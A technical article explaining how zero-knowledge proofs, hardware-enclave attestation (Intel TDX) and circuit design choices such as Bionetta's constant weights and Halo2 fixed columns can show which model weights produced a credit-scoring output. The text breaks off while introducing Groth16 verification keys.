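# Using Hardware Enclaves to Certify the Weights in Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Model Computation

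## What a proof of model computation shows, and what an enclave attestation shows

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. A hardware enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs there. An enclave can also obtain a signed statement about its own software. Both techniques interest companies that sell access to a machine-learning model while keeping secret its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. A customer sees only an answer and has to trust the company about the rest. Each technique lets the customer check part of what they would otherwise have to take on trust.

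Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an outside firm. For one applicant, the firm returns a score below the bank's cut-off, with a proof that "the model" computed it. The bank verifies the proof and refuses the loan. The applicant complains, and a lawyer at the bank asks which model computed the score. It might be the one the bank's risk team examined in the spring, or one the firm has since put in its place. The bank can't tell which from its check of the proof. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of substitution a client wants ruled out, in which a provider routes a request to a smaller, less capable model.

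### The refusal written as an equation

Suppose the firm's model is tiny. It takes the applicant's income x, the number of missed payments w₁ and the outstanding debt w₂, and computes a score y:

3x − 2w₁ − w₂ = y

For an income of 10, four missed payments and a debt of 15, the score is 7. The bank refuses anyone below 10.

A proof system checks equations, so someone must first rewrite the program as equations. Each equation is a *constraint*, and the full set is a *circuit*. The numbers in it belong to a finite field, in practice the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, note that any computable function can be written this way, with the general form C(x, w) = y. The toy model needs one constraint. A neural network needs a great many, and some of its steps, such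 as the function max(0, x), are hard to express as sums and products. For those steps, the prover (the party making the proof, here the firm) shows that the input and output appear as a pair in a precomputed table.

Both sides know the income and the score, which are the *public input*. The missed payments and the debt come from a credit file that the firm may not hand over. They are the *witness*, the values a prover supplies privately to make the equations hold. The 3, the 2 and the unwritten 1 in front of w₂ are *constants*, which were fixed when the firm built the circuit and cannot change from one proof to the next. Here the constants are also the model's weights, but the weights can be put in the witness instead. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses that arrangement to illustrate the field.

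Before anyone can prove anything, a *setup* step turns the circuit into two pieces of data. The firm needs the *proving key* to make proofs for that circuit, and the bank needs the *verification key*, which is short, to check them. Peng and colleagues set out the three procedures involved:

- KEYGEN takes a security parameter and the circuit C, and outputs the proving key and the verification key.
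- PROVE takes the proving key, the public input and the witness, and outputs a proof π.
- VERIFY takes the verification key, the public input and π, and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

VERIFY does not use the witness. It also usually takes far less compute than PROVE, so a client can check a computation that it lacks the resources to repeat.

Everything the bank holds at this point applies only to one circuit. If the firm had written 5 instead of 3, it would have run setup on that other circuit, obtained a different pair of keys, and made proofs that also pass against those keys.

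The toy equation's second weakness is that the firm could reach any score it liked by inventing a credit file. With x = 10 and y = 7, it could claim no missed payments and a debt of 23, or any other pair for which 2w₁ + w₂ = 23. The usual remedy is a *commitment*, a short value that fixes some data. The credit bureau publishes a commitment to the applicant's file, and extra constraints in the circuit recompute the commitment from w₁ and w₂ and check that it matches the published one. A commitment must be binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different data. It can also be hiding, meaning that nobody can read the data from it.

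The result has three useful properties. Completeness means the bank accepts if the equations hold and the firm follows the procedure. Soundness means a cheating firm cannot get the bank to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the bank learns nothing from the proof beyond the truth of the statement.

A statement can itself reveal private information. For example, a bank that knows the constants can work out that 2w₁ + w₂ = 23 without using the proof. When a commitment is involved, the proof must also show that the prover knows suitable private values, not just that such values exist. The word "knowledge" in "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge", the common zk-SNARK family, refers to this stronger property.

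The bank has learned that the equations represented by its verification key give 7 for an income of 10 and the file the bureau committed to, but it does not yet know whose equations they are.

### What an enclave can sign

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, relies on hardware rather than on the algebra behind a proof. Some enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single program. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, which vendors call a confidential virtual machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running AI models in enclaves, both kinds share three features: even the operating system's kernel cannot access the enclave's memory, the usual debugging facilities are off, and the hardware can produce a signed document showing that the expected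 code is running.

That document is an *attestation report*. It contains a *measurement*, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the enclave's code and initial state. It also contains *report data*, a field that code inside the enclave can set to any value, usually another hash. The secret key that signs the report is the *attestation key*. The scheme assumes that this key stays secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign reports for enclaves that never existed. Published attacks have extracted such keys.

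The general vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises that evidence by comparing it with reference values, the hashes it expects to see. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce honest evidence. In the loan case, the scoring firm's enclave is the attester, the chip maker is the endorser, and the bank is the verifier.

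"Attestation" also has a looser meaning. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, applies the word to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but an enclave's report covers none of these.

### One Intel TDX report, from creation to checking

TDX makes a good worked example because its documentation is public and its steps are distinct. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by IBM researchers, covers every step. The scoring firm rents a machine from a cloud company and starts a confidential virtual machine on it. Intel calls this virtual machine a trust domain, but it is called "the guest" below. The cloud company's hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, counts as a possible attacker throughout.

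The hypervisor must load the guest's first memory pages through the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in its own processor mode. For each page, the module uses SHA-384 to hash the page's address into a register called MRTD, then hashes in the contents, 256 bytes at a time. A final call permanently fixes the register's value. A hypervisor that substitutes a different page therefore produces a different MRTD.

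MRTD covers less than one might expect, because these first pages hold only the guest's virtual firmware. The operating system and the applications load later, and four run-time registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], are there to record them. All four start at zero and change by one rule:

RTMR[i] ← SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ new value)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The guest can add to such a register but cannot rewind it, so the final value depends on every entry and on the order of the entries. By convention the firmware records its configuration in RTMR[0] and the kernel, the initial file system and the boot parameters in RTMR[1], while RTMR[2] is for applications. Each layer has to measure the next one before starting it. A program that nobody hashes into a register leaves no trace in the report, which matters a good deal if that program is the one handling the weights.

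To get a report, the guest calls the TDX module and passes in 64 bytes of report data, enough for one 512-bit hash or for a 256-bit hash and a 256-bit random number. Cheng and colleagues describe two uses for this data. A remote party can send a random number, called a nonce, and check that the report contains it, which shows that the report is fresh. A server can also include the hash of its public key so that a client can confirm the key belongs to that enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that in attestation schemes for machine learning, code in the enclave hashes an operation's inputs and outputs and includes those hashes in the evidence. The processor does not check the 64 bytes. Their meaning depends on the code that wrote them, and the only evidence of what that code is comes from the measurement elsewhere in the same report.

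The processor returns a structure containing the report data, the measurement registers and version information about the platform. It protects the structure with a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key that never leaves the processor. Other software on the same machine can ask the processor to confirm the checksum, but a remote party such as a bank cannot.

A second enclave, called the quoting enclave, closes that gap. It is a small SGX program written by Intel that runs on the same host. It confirms the checksum and then signs the structure with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed result a quote. The quote is the attestation report in the sense used above, and it can be sent to other machines.

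To check that the attestation key is genuine, the bank still has to follow a chain of certificates. The quoting enclave generates the attestation key pair and sends the public half to another Intel enclave on the machine, which certifies it with a provisioning certification key. Intel certifies that key after the platform has registered with Intel's provisioning service. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes the same chain. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a shorter one, in which the provisioning key signs the quote directly. According to Intel's developer guide, however, the quoting enclave signs the quote with the attestation key, as in the longer chain.

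The bank's checks, in the order Cheng and colleagues give them, run as follows:

1. The nonce in the quote is the one the bank sent.
2. The signatures are valid all the way from the quote up to the certificate that Intel issued.
3. Intel has revoked none of the keys in the chain, and the platform's firmware and processor versions are up to date.
4. The values in MRTD and the run-time registers match the bank's reference values.

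The last check matters most, because without a reference value the bank can't tell what a 48-byte measurement represents. If the bank's only source for that value is the scoring firm, a match shows only that the firm is running what it said it would run.

On AMD's chips, a separate security processor generates and signs the report, with no quoting enclave. Intel's method is also changing. The TDX module specification from Intel (2025) lists a "Security Engine-Based" method next to the SGX-based one, and in February 2026 Intel released a draft of a quoting extension to the module for community review. Attestation will likely still use a measurement, report data, a signature and a reference value even if the arrangement of enclaves changes.

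### The two guarantees compared

| | Proof of model computation | Enclave attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank learns | This input and this output satisfy a fixed set of equations | A genuine chip loaded software with this hash, and that software supplied these 64 bytes |
| What it covers | One run of the model | The software as loaded, plus whatever the guest recorded later |
| What it rests on | Hard mathematical problems, and a sound proof system | The chip maker's hardware, signed software, keys and certificate service |
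| Cost to produce | Moderate to high | Low |

A proof of model computation establishes a mathematical relation. If the proof system is sound, the proof's reliability does not depend on who owned the machine, what else was running on it or whether its operator is honest. An enclave attestation is a signed claim, so its reliability depends on the signer.

TDX requires trust in a fairly long list of components. Cheng and colleagues count the processor, the TDX module, the loaders that start it, the architectural enclaves, Intel's provisioning service and all the software inside the guest. Intel publishes source code for the module, the loaders and the attestation software, but a customer still has to trust that the version Intel signed matches the published source. TDX is also not designed to resist fault injection or side channels (leaks through timing or power use).

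*SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX, notes that an attestation report shows the enclave as it stood at initialisation and that a remote verifier cannot see later changes. TDX partly addresses this with run-time registers, where the guest can record later measurements, but these hold only what the guest's software writes to them. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library inside the enclave could therefore swap the weights after measurement without changing the report. A proof has no such gap for the run it covers, because its equations contain the weights and do not hold for a model with different ones.

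An enclave is faster than a proof and can handle a wider range of tasks. Peng and colleagues rate its running overhead as low and its power of verification as "limited". Chantasantitam and colleagues cite earlier work in which proving the training of a logistic regression, about the simplest model in common use, took between 518 and 4,200 times as long as the training. An enclave can run ordinary software on ordinary files at close to normal speed, including tasks that would be tedious to write out as equations, such as fetching a file, hashing it and converting its format.

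### Which numbers, and how they came about

The lawyer's question at the bank contains two questions. The first, *weight identity*, is whether the firm used exactly the numbers 3, 2 and 1 that the risk team examined in the spring. The second, *weight origin*, is how those numbers were produced: which loans the firm trained the model on, what procedure it used, and who did the work.

Knowing the identity of a model's weights does not establish their origin, or vice versa. If a competitor steals the firm's weights and runs them, an identity check passes even though the competitor trained nothing. If the firm retrains on the same loans with the same code but a different random seed, the weights differ, although their origin is the same in every respect a regulator would care about. A bank cannot tell from a perfect match of weights whether the model was trained on applicants' postcodes, unless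 somebody has separately documented how those weights were produced.

Research on verifiable machine learning already divides along this line. In the survey by Peng and colleagues, verifiable inference certifies that a specified model produced a given prediction, while verifiable training certifies that the weights came from a declared procedure run on committed data. In everyday usage, people call both "provenance". Chantasantitam and colleagues use "output provenance" in a third sense, to mean which operation inside an enclave wrote a particular output. A vendor who promises "provable model provenance" could mean any of the three, so the first thing to ask is which one they mean.

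It is hard to prove even which model produced the score. The risk team examined a *checkpoint*, the file of weights as the firm trained or released it. That file has a name, a version number and a hash that anyone with a copy can recompute. To build the circuit, the firm rounded the checkpoint's fractional weights to whole numbers and wrote them into equations as field elements. The proof shows that the score of 7 was computed with those whole numbers, but it doesn't show that they came from the named checkpoint.

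## Writing the weights into the circuit as constants

Where the scoring firm puts its rounded weights in the circuit determines whether it can later swap them without the bank noticing. In the loan example the weights were constants, but proving tools offer other arrangements. The *Visibility* page in the documentation for ezkl, an open-source tool that turns trained models into circuits, compares several arrangements using the function f(x, y) = cx + y, where x and y are inputs and c = 3 is the only weight.

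### Four treatments of a weight

If c is a *public input*, the firm sends it to the bank with every proof. If the firm later sends a different c, the bank can see the change and reject the proof. But the firm has to reveal c, which a company that sells access to a model will rarely want to do.

If c is part of the *private witness*, the firm can choose a new value for every proof. With x, y and c all private and only the result z public, a valid proof shows that the firm knows three numbers for which cx + y = z. Anyone can find such numbers for any z. ezkl puts weights in the private witness by default, so a bank that receives an ezkl proof should ask about the settings before it concludes anything about the model.

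The firm can also keep c in the witness and *commit* to it, as the credit bureau does with the applicant's file. To switch to a new model, the firm publishes a new hash and keeps the same circuit and both keys. The constraints that recompute the hash make proving slower.

If c is a *circuit constant*, the bank never sees the 3, and the firm can change it only by running setup on a new circuit and giving the bank a new verification key. This helps little if the bank installs every new key without asking why it changed.

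| Treatment of the weights | Who can change them after setup | What the verifier learns about them |
|---|---|---|
| Public input | The prover, in any proof, but in plain view | Every weight |
| Private witness | The prover, in any proof, unnoticed | Only that some weights fit the result |
| Witness checked against a commitment | The prover, if the verifier accepts a new commitment | That the weights match a known hash |
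| Circuit constant | Nobody, without a new setup and a new verification key | That every proof under one key uses the same weights |

### Bionetta's relation

Bionetta is a proving framework built around the last of these treatments. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from Distributed Lab and Rarimo, which develops a privacy-preserving identity protocol, describes its design. In the intended use, a phone runs a neural network on a photo of its user's face and proves to a program on the Ethereum blockchain that the photo shows a live person, or the same person as before. The photo stays on the phone. The input is therefore private and the weights are public, the reverse of the loan case.

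Write θ for all the weights together and f for the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations that uses them. A *relation* specifies which public and private values count as a valid pair. The report puts two of them side by side:

- Usual relation: public (y, θ), private x, such that y ≈ f(x; θ).
- Bionetta's relation for a given θ: public y, private x, such that y ≈ f(x; θ).

The sign ≈ allows for rounding. In the usual relation, θ is one of the values that come with each proof, so a single setup serves every model with the same architecture. In Bionetta's relation, θ is a fixed parameter, so each set of weights has its own relation. The developer trains the network, extracts θ and writes it into the circuit's source code before running setup.

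*Bionetta* attributes the first form to most existing frameworks. This is slightly oversimplified, since ezkl hides the weights by default, but it doesn't affect the efficiency argument, because hidden weights can also vary from proof to proof. Making the weights public inputs does add work for the verifier. Bionetta uses a variant of Groth16, a proof system known for very short proofs. A Groth16 verification key contains one element for each public input, and the verifier has to do a separate calculation with each, so a model with a million public weights would need a million key elements and a million calculations.

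### Why multiplying by a constant is free

Bionetta's circuits are *rank-1 constraint systems*, or R1CS. List all the values in a computation as a vector z, with the number 1 in first place. Every constraint then has the form

(ℓ · z) × (r · z) = (o · z)

where ℓ, r and o are vectors of constants. Each bracket is a weighted sum of as many values as one likes. Multiplying a value by a constant only changes a coefficient inside a bracket, and adding a value only puts another term there. Neither needs a constraint of its own. The prover pays for a constraint when two values that are both unknown at setup have to be multiplied together.

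Plonk, another common way of writing circuits, works with smaller pieces. Each *gate* takes a left value l, a right value r and an output value o, and enforces

q_M·l·r + q_L·l + q_R·r + q_O·o + q_C = 0

The five q's are constants, so a weight can be one of them, and multiplying by it then needs no extra gates. But a basic gate takes only two input values, so a sum of a hundred terms needs a long chain of gates.

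Dovhopolyi and Zakharov (2025), in *R1CS vs Plonk*, a post on Rarimo's blog, compiled a linear model with 100 inputs and one output in both styles and counted:

| | R1CS constraints | Plonk gates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights supplied with each proof | 100 | 201 |
| Weights as constants | 1 | 100 |

For n inputs, the general formulas are n and 2n + 1 in the first row, and 1 and n in the second. They also timed a model with n inputs and n outputs. Increasing n from 100 to 500 gives the model about 25 times as many weights, but the proving time hardly changed when the weights were constants in R1CS.

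Halo2, the proof system behind ezkl and several rivals, is a more flexible relative of Plonk. Its circuits are grids of rows and columns in which the designer can define custom gates. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a Halo2 compiler with a gate that computes a whole dot product in one row. If the grid has N columns, the row holds (N − 1)/2 products, rounded down. The compiler can also have the prover compute a matrix product B = WA outside the circuit. The circuit then multiplies both sides by a random vector and checks that the results agree, which takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. Bionetta's developers say that each addition adds gates in Halo2, which is true of simple gates, but a well-designed circuit uses fewer rows than the weight count suggests, though wider rows take more work to prove.

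Writing the weights as constants saves R1CS constraints only in products where one factor is a constant. Where a network multiplies two values that both depend on the input, every product still requires a constraint. *Bionetta* gives the example of a block in image networks that rescales each channel of an image by a factor computed from the same image. Attention, the central operation in language models, also multiplies pairs of computed values, so constants would help less there.

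### A layer with six weights

Suppose the firm extends its loan model. It now takes three private inputs, the income x₁, the missed payments x₂ and the debt x₃, and returns two public outputs, a score y₁ and an estimate y₂ of the loss if the applicant defaults. This is a layer y = Wx + b, where W has two rows of three weights and b has two offsets:

y₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2

y₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 4

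An applicant with an income of 10, four missed payments and a debt of 15 gets a score of 9 and a loss estimate of 44.

If the firm supplies the weights with each proof, the circuit can't contain the 3 or the −2. It contains placeholders W₁₁, W₁₂ and so on, and each product of a placeholder and an input needs a constraint. For the score, with t₁ and t₂ as intermediate results, these are:

W₁₁ × x₁ = t₁

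W₁₂ × x₂ = t₂

W₁₃ × x₃ = y₁ − t₁ − t₂ − b₁

The last constraint handles both the third product and the addition. Three more constraints give the loss estimate, for a total of six. A compiler that used a separate constraint for each sum would need eight.

With the weights as constants, the whole layer is

(3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2) × 1 = y₁

(−x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 4) × 1 = y₂

and the count falls from six to two. In Plonk, by Dovhopolyi and Zakharov's formulas, it falls from 14 to six.

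Zakharov, Antadze and Kurbatov, in a post introducing Bionetta, use a matrix of the same size and put the cost at zero constraints. Whether that is right depends on what happens to y. Circom, the language in which Bionetta writes its circuits, can remove a linear constraint by solving it for one private value and substituting the result everywhere else. As Circom's *Constraint simplification* explains, the compiler can't do this to public inputs and outputs, because they belong to the statement that the prover is proving. Here y₁ and y₂ are public, so two constraints remain. If y₁ were a hidden value that the next step squared, the circuit would need only

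(3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2) × (3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 2) = s

The squaring already needs a constraint, and that constraint can include the linear layer. So the correct number of added constraints is zero for linear layers inside a network and one per output for a layer whose outputs are public.

Either way, the firm still needs the credit bureau's commitment to tie x to a real applicant.

### Activations

A network made only of linear layers collapses into a single linear layer, so designers insert a non-linear *activation* between the layers, most often ReLU, which is max(0, x). Bionetta's constraints come from these activations. A finite field has no negative numbers, so the circuit must find the sign of x from its binary digits. The prover supplies each digit d, the constraint d × (1 − d) = 0 forces it to be 0 or 1, and one more multiplication selects either x or 0. In the 254-bit field that Bionetta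 uses, one ReLU takes about 255 constraints.

One example from Zakharov and colleagues is a network that recognizes a handwritten digit in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, using a layer of 64 neurons followed by a layer of ten. The network has 50,816 weights and 74 activations, and its circuit has slightly more than 19,500 constraints. The activations account for about 18,900 of these, at 255 each, and the multiplications by weights add no constraints.

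A later version of the framework replaces Groth16 with UltraGroth, which adds lookup tables. The prover cuts each value into chunks of k bits and shows that every chunk appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. For L activations the total cost is then roughly

2ᵏ⁺¹ + 254L / k

A larger k means fewer chunks but a longer table, and the best value for typical networks is around 18. Verification takes one more pairing (the main elliptic-curve operation in the check) and one more hash than in Groth16.

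*Bionetta* illustrates the combined effect of constant weights and a lookup table with a layer of 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs followed by ReLU. The estimate for Halo2 is 2,000 × 100, or about 200,000 gates. For Bionetta with k = 8 it is 2⁹ + 254 × 100 / 8, or about 3,700 constraints, a ratio of 54. Both figures are calculations by Bionetta's developers, not timings, and the Halo2 estimate assumes one gate per weight. With Chen and colleagues' dot-product gate and a grid wide enough for ten products per row, the same layer would need about 20,000 rows. The constants account for only part of the gain, because without the lookup table the 100 activations alone would need about 25,500 constraints.

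### Rounding one weight to an integer

*Quantisation* turns a checkpoint's fractional weights into field elements by rounding. Bionetta multiplies each weight by 2^ρ, rounds to the nearest integer and, if the result is negative, adds the field's prime p. The exponent ρ sets the precision.

Take a weight of −0.3, with ρ = 5 and a small prime, 9,967. The report works through this case:

1. Scale: −0.3 × 32 = −9.6.
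2. Round: −10.
3. Move into the field: 9,967 − 10 = 9,957.

The circuit contains the constant 9,957, which represents −10 in the field. An input of 0.2 becomes 6, so the prover computes −10 × 6 = −60, or 9,907 in the field. Both factors were scaled by 2⁵, so the product is scaled by 2¹⁰. Dividing −60 by 1,024 gives about −0.059, compared with the exact answer of −0.06.

In practice ρ is much larger. Zakharov and colleagues recommend about 20 to 35, and their digit reader uses 20. The first constant in its generated weights file is hexadecimal b75d, or 46,941 in decimal, which represents a weight of about 0.0448.

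Each multiplication adds another ρ bits of scale, so a deep network would soon overflow a 254-bit field. An earlier tool, keras2circom, has to shrink its scaling factor as networks get deeper, to about 340 at 30 layers, which leaves little precision. Bionetta instead removes the extra scale by dropping the lowest binary digits. On its own, that step would take about 255 constraints per value, because the circuit would have to split the value into digits. ReLU already requires this split, so Bionetta cuts the scale there without adding constraints.

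Quantisation matters to the bank because it changes the checkpoint's weights before they become constants. At ρ = 5, a weight of −0.3 rounds to the constant −10, which represents −0.3125. Every weight between about −0.328 and −0.297 rounds to the same constant, so two slightly different checkpoints can produce identical circuits. One checkpoint also produces different circuits at different precisions, since −0.3 becomes −314,573 at ρ = 20. In either case, a hash of the checkpoint will not match a hash of the constants. Anyone who wants to link the constants to the checkpoint needs the checkpoint, the exact conversion rule and a reason to believe that the firm applied it.

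### What the developers measured

Every comparison in this part comes from Bionetta's own developers, who also designed most of the test models.

The earlier results, in *Benchmarking Bionetta, the client-side zkML framework*, predate the lookup tables. They compare Bionetta with keras2circom, ezkl, deep-prove and zkml (Chen and colleagues' compiler) on a computer with a six-core 2.6 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. The seven test networks use only fully connected layers and ReLU, and take images of 28 by 28 pixels as input. Two have large matrices and only ten activations, which is the best case for free linear operations, while two have thousands of activations and comparatively few weights, which is the worst case. Two more have many weights and many activations, as a production model would.

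On one of the nearly linear networks, Bionetta generated proofs 237 times faster than keras2circom, 421 times faster than ezkl and 86 times faster than zkml. On one of the production-like networks, it was 8.9, 6.1 and 2.4 times faster, respectively. The production-like results are a better guide to what a bank or a credit-scoring firm might see. Deep-prove, which uses a different family of proofs, generated proofs faster than Bionetta.

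Bionetta's clearest advantage is the small size of its proofs and verification keys. *Bionetta* reports a proof size of 320 bytes for any model and a verification key of about 3 KB for the tested models. Verification keys reach 650 KB for zkml and 4.2 MB for ezkl. Chen and colleagues measured zkml's proofs at between 6.6 and 28.7 KB. Deep-prove's proofs can run to several megabytes. These differences matter a great deal on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte a program handles. A bank with an ordinary server could handle any of these sizes, except perhaps deep-prove's largest proofs.

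Slides by the same developers, Distributed Lab's *Bionetta* (2025), describe a larger network for detecting live faces, with about 1.5 million weights. Its circuit had a million constraints in the first version, and a proof took about 20 seconds and 1.5 GB of memory. Dovhopolyi and Zakharov later gave a figure of roughly 100,000 constraints for a liveness model with lookup tables. The largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with less than a terabyte of memory was a reduced version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and one proof took about an hour.

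### What constants cost

The most obvious drawback is that new weights make a new circuit, so developers must recompile it and replace the verifier whenever the firm retrains its model. Dovhopolyi and Zakharov consider this reasonable because weights change only at retraining, while users make proofs all the time. A firm that updates its credit model every quarter could probably manage this, but one that adjusts it nightly could not and would do better with committed weights.

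In Groth16 and UltraGroth, each new circuit also needs a new *trusted setup*. Whoever runs it draws several random numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who knows them can forge proofs of false statements. Halo2 with the commitment scheme that Chen and colleagues favour can reuse one setup, carried out by more than 75 participants, for all models up to a certain size. Each new model needs only new keys derived from that setup.

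Compilation is also slow, partly because it takes on some of the work removed from the proof. According to the benchmark post, Bionetta can take 2,000 times as long as ezkl or zkml to compile the same model. The post argues that this hardly matters because developers compile each model only once. Circom's documentation similarly warns that its most thorough simplification setting can run for hours or exhaust the machine's memory on circuits with millions of constraints.

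Bionetta also supports few kinds of model. It handles the standard image-recognition networks MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, but not arbitrary models in the common ONNX exchange format. Its developers get their best results from networks they design to have few activations. One such design passes each layer's values through a narrow middle stage and applies ReLU only there, which loses some accuracy. Distributed Lab concedes that these networks are very hard to train. A firm that already has a credit model would not want to redesign it just for the proof.

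The last restriction need not apply to the loan case, because using constants does not force the scoring firm to publish anything. *Bionetta* requires the weights and the architecture to be public, and justifies this by the needs of decentralised identity. There is also a practical reason. The user makes the proof, so the user's phone must have the proving key, and ezkl's documentation notes that anyone with that key can extract constant weights from it. The scoring firm makes its own proofs, so it can keep the proving key private and give the bank only the verification key, which does not list the weights.

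But in Bionetta's setting, publishing the weights also lets anyone read the constants in the circuit and compare them with the released checkpoint, rounded in the same way. The bank cannot read the constants because the firm sent it only a verification key of a few kilobytes.

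## How far the verification key identifies the weights

If every set of weights produced its own verification key, the bank could identify the model by a hash of its key. The risk team would record the hash in the spring, and the lawyer could later compare it with the hash of the key used to accept the disputed score. Whether this works depends on the proof system. A Halo2 key contains a fingerprint of any weights that the firm wrote into the circuit as constants, but two Groth16 keys can match even when the weights differ.

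### The columns behind a Halo2 key

A Halo2 circuit is a grid with three kinds of column. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, a paper on making neural networks cheaper to prove, describe them. *Fixed* columns hold values that the developer sets when building the circuit. *Advice* columns hold the prover's private values for one proof, and *instance* columns hold the public ones. TeleSparse puts a layer's weights in a fixed column, one per row, and every row has to satisfy

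weight × input + total so far = new total

For the firm's layer of six weights, and the applicant with an income of 10, four missed payments and a debt of 15, the grid looks like this:

| Row | Weight (fixed) | Input (advice) | Total so far (advice) | New total (advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 3 | −1 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| 4 | −1 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −6 | 14 |
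| 6 | 2 | 15 | 14 | 44 |

The total in row 3 is the score, 9, and the total in row 6 is the loss estimate, 44. The starting totals, 2 and 4, are the layer's offsets, which the circuit also has to fix as constants. Further constraints carry each total down to the next row.

Setup turns each fixed column into a polynomial that passes through the column's values, and commits to that polynomial. The commitment is a single point on an elliptic curve, however long the column is. The source code of *halo2_proofs 0.3.2*, a version of Halo2 published on Docs.rs, defines the verification key as these commitments plus the size of the grid, the form of the gates, and commitments that encode which cells must be equal. The proving key also contains the columns themselves. Another version of the library, which the group Privacy Scaling Explorations maintains, also keeps commitments to the fixed columns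 in its verification key.

This clears up an apparent contradiction between two accounts. The documentation for ezkl, which builds on Halo2, tells users that fixed weights are "not part of the verifying key", and Maheri and colleagues write that the key includes commitments to the columns where the weights sit. Both are right, because the numbers are absent and a commitment to them is present. ezkl's own phrase for this is an "implicit commitment". (In a later passage on privacy, *TeleSparse* places the commitment to the weights in the proof and the commitments to the prover's values in the key. The source code supports the earlier version.)

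All of this applies only to weights the firm has marked as fixed. By default, ezkl puts the weights in advice columns, and the verification key contains no commitment to them.

### Recomputing the key

In the code on Docs.rs, the function that generates the verification key takes the public parameters and the circuit as its only arguments and draws no random numbers. Anyone who has the weights, the compiler and the public parameters can therefore generate the same key as the firm. If the bank's risk team had kept a copy of the weights from its spring examination, it could rebuild the key and compare it with the firm's.

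A match would be strong evidence, because the firm would have to break the commitment scheme to produce the same commitment from different columns. With the scheme that Chen and colleagues favour, this holds only if nobody kept the secret number from the shared setup, since anyone who knows it can find two columns with the same commitment. The prover and the verifier also include a hash of the key when they compute a proof's random challenges, so the firm cannot make a proof for one key and pass it off under another.

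A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the firm might have changed the weights, or it might have used a different rounding precision, a newer compiler, or another arrangement of the same cells. Maheri and colleagues point out that in practice a fixed column mixes weights with other constants and the switches that turn gates on and off. The bank therefore needs the exact build as well as the checkpoint.

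Two models can also have different keys and behave identically. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so a developer can double every weight and offset feeding a neuron, halve every weight leaving it, and get the same outputs. *TeleSparse* calls this *teleportation* and uses it to narrow the range of values that the circuit's lookup tables have to cover. It also prunes the model, setting unimportant weights to zero so that the circuit can leave out their rows. For ResNet-20, a small image network, pruning half the weights and rescaling the rest cut the prover's memory from 120 GB to 40 GB and the proving time from 564 to 307 seconds. Accuracy inside the circuit fell from 67.9% to 67.2%. These savings in memory and time give a firm a legitimate reason to prove a model whose weights differ from those in its checkpoint.

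### Testing a guess at secret weights

If the bank can rebuild the key from the right weights, so can anyone else who has or can guess them. ezkl's documentation warns of "dictionary attacks", in which an outsider tries candidates from a list until one fits. A commitment scheme can add a random *blinding* value so that committing twice to the same data gives unrelated results. These attacks work because the key generation code uses a fixed default value instead.

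How much this matters depends on what the outsider already knows. Suppose a rival knows the firm's compiler, its settings and its two offsets, and that each of the six weights is a whole number from −8 to 7. A laptop could try all 16⁶ (about 16.8 million) combinations. A network with thousands of unknown weights has far too many combinations to try. But if the rival suspects that the firm used a particular openly released model, the rival has only one candidate to test. The same is true of a former employee with an old copy of the weights.

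Maheri and colleagues argue that a verifier learns nothing about the weights except the *sparsity ratio*, the share of weights removed by pruning. The size of the key reveals this ratio, so they suggest padding the circuit with dummy constraints to obscure it. In their privacy theorem, they claim that someone without the weights could simulate everything the verifier sees. This claim is too strong for an unblinded key, because someone with the correct candidate weights could tell the real key from a simulated one.

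The proofs also leak information about the weights, and each new proof adds more. With each proof, a Halo2 prover sends the value of each fixed column's polynomial at a random point. Each value gives one linear equation in the column's entries, so a verifier who collects as many proofs as the column has rows can solve for every entry. Recovering a column with a million rows would take about a million proofs, which is a lot for one bank but not for a national credit bureau. A firm that wants its weights to stay secret for years should not rely on fixed columns.

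ezkl recommends using an explicit commitment in the proof file, rather than the verification key, to sign the weights or tie them to another model. The commitment is easier to use as an identifier for the weights because the key changes whenever any part of the circuit changes.

### What goes into a Groth16 key

Bionetta uses a variant of Groth16, whose verification key has a different structure. In *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, Groth builds the key from five secret random numbers, α, β, γ, δ and x. Below, τ replaces x to avoid confusion with the applicant's data.

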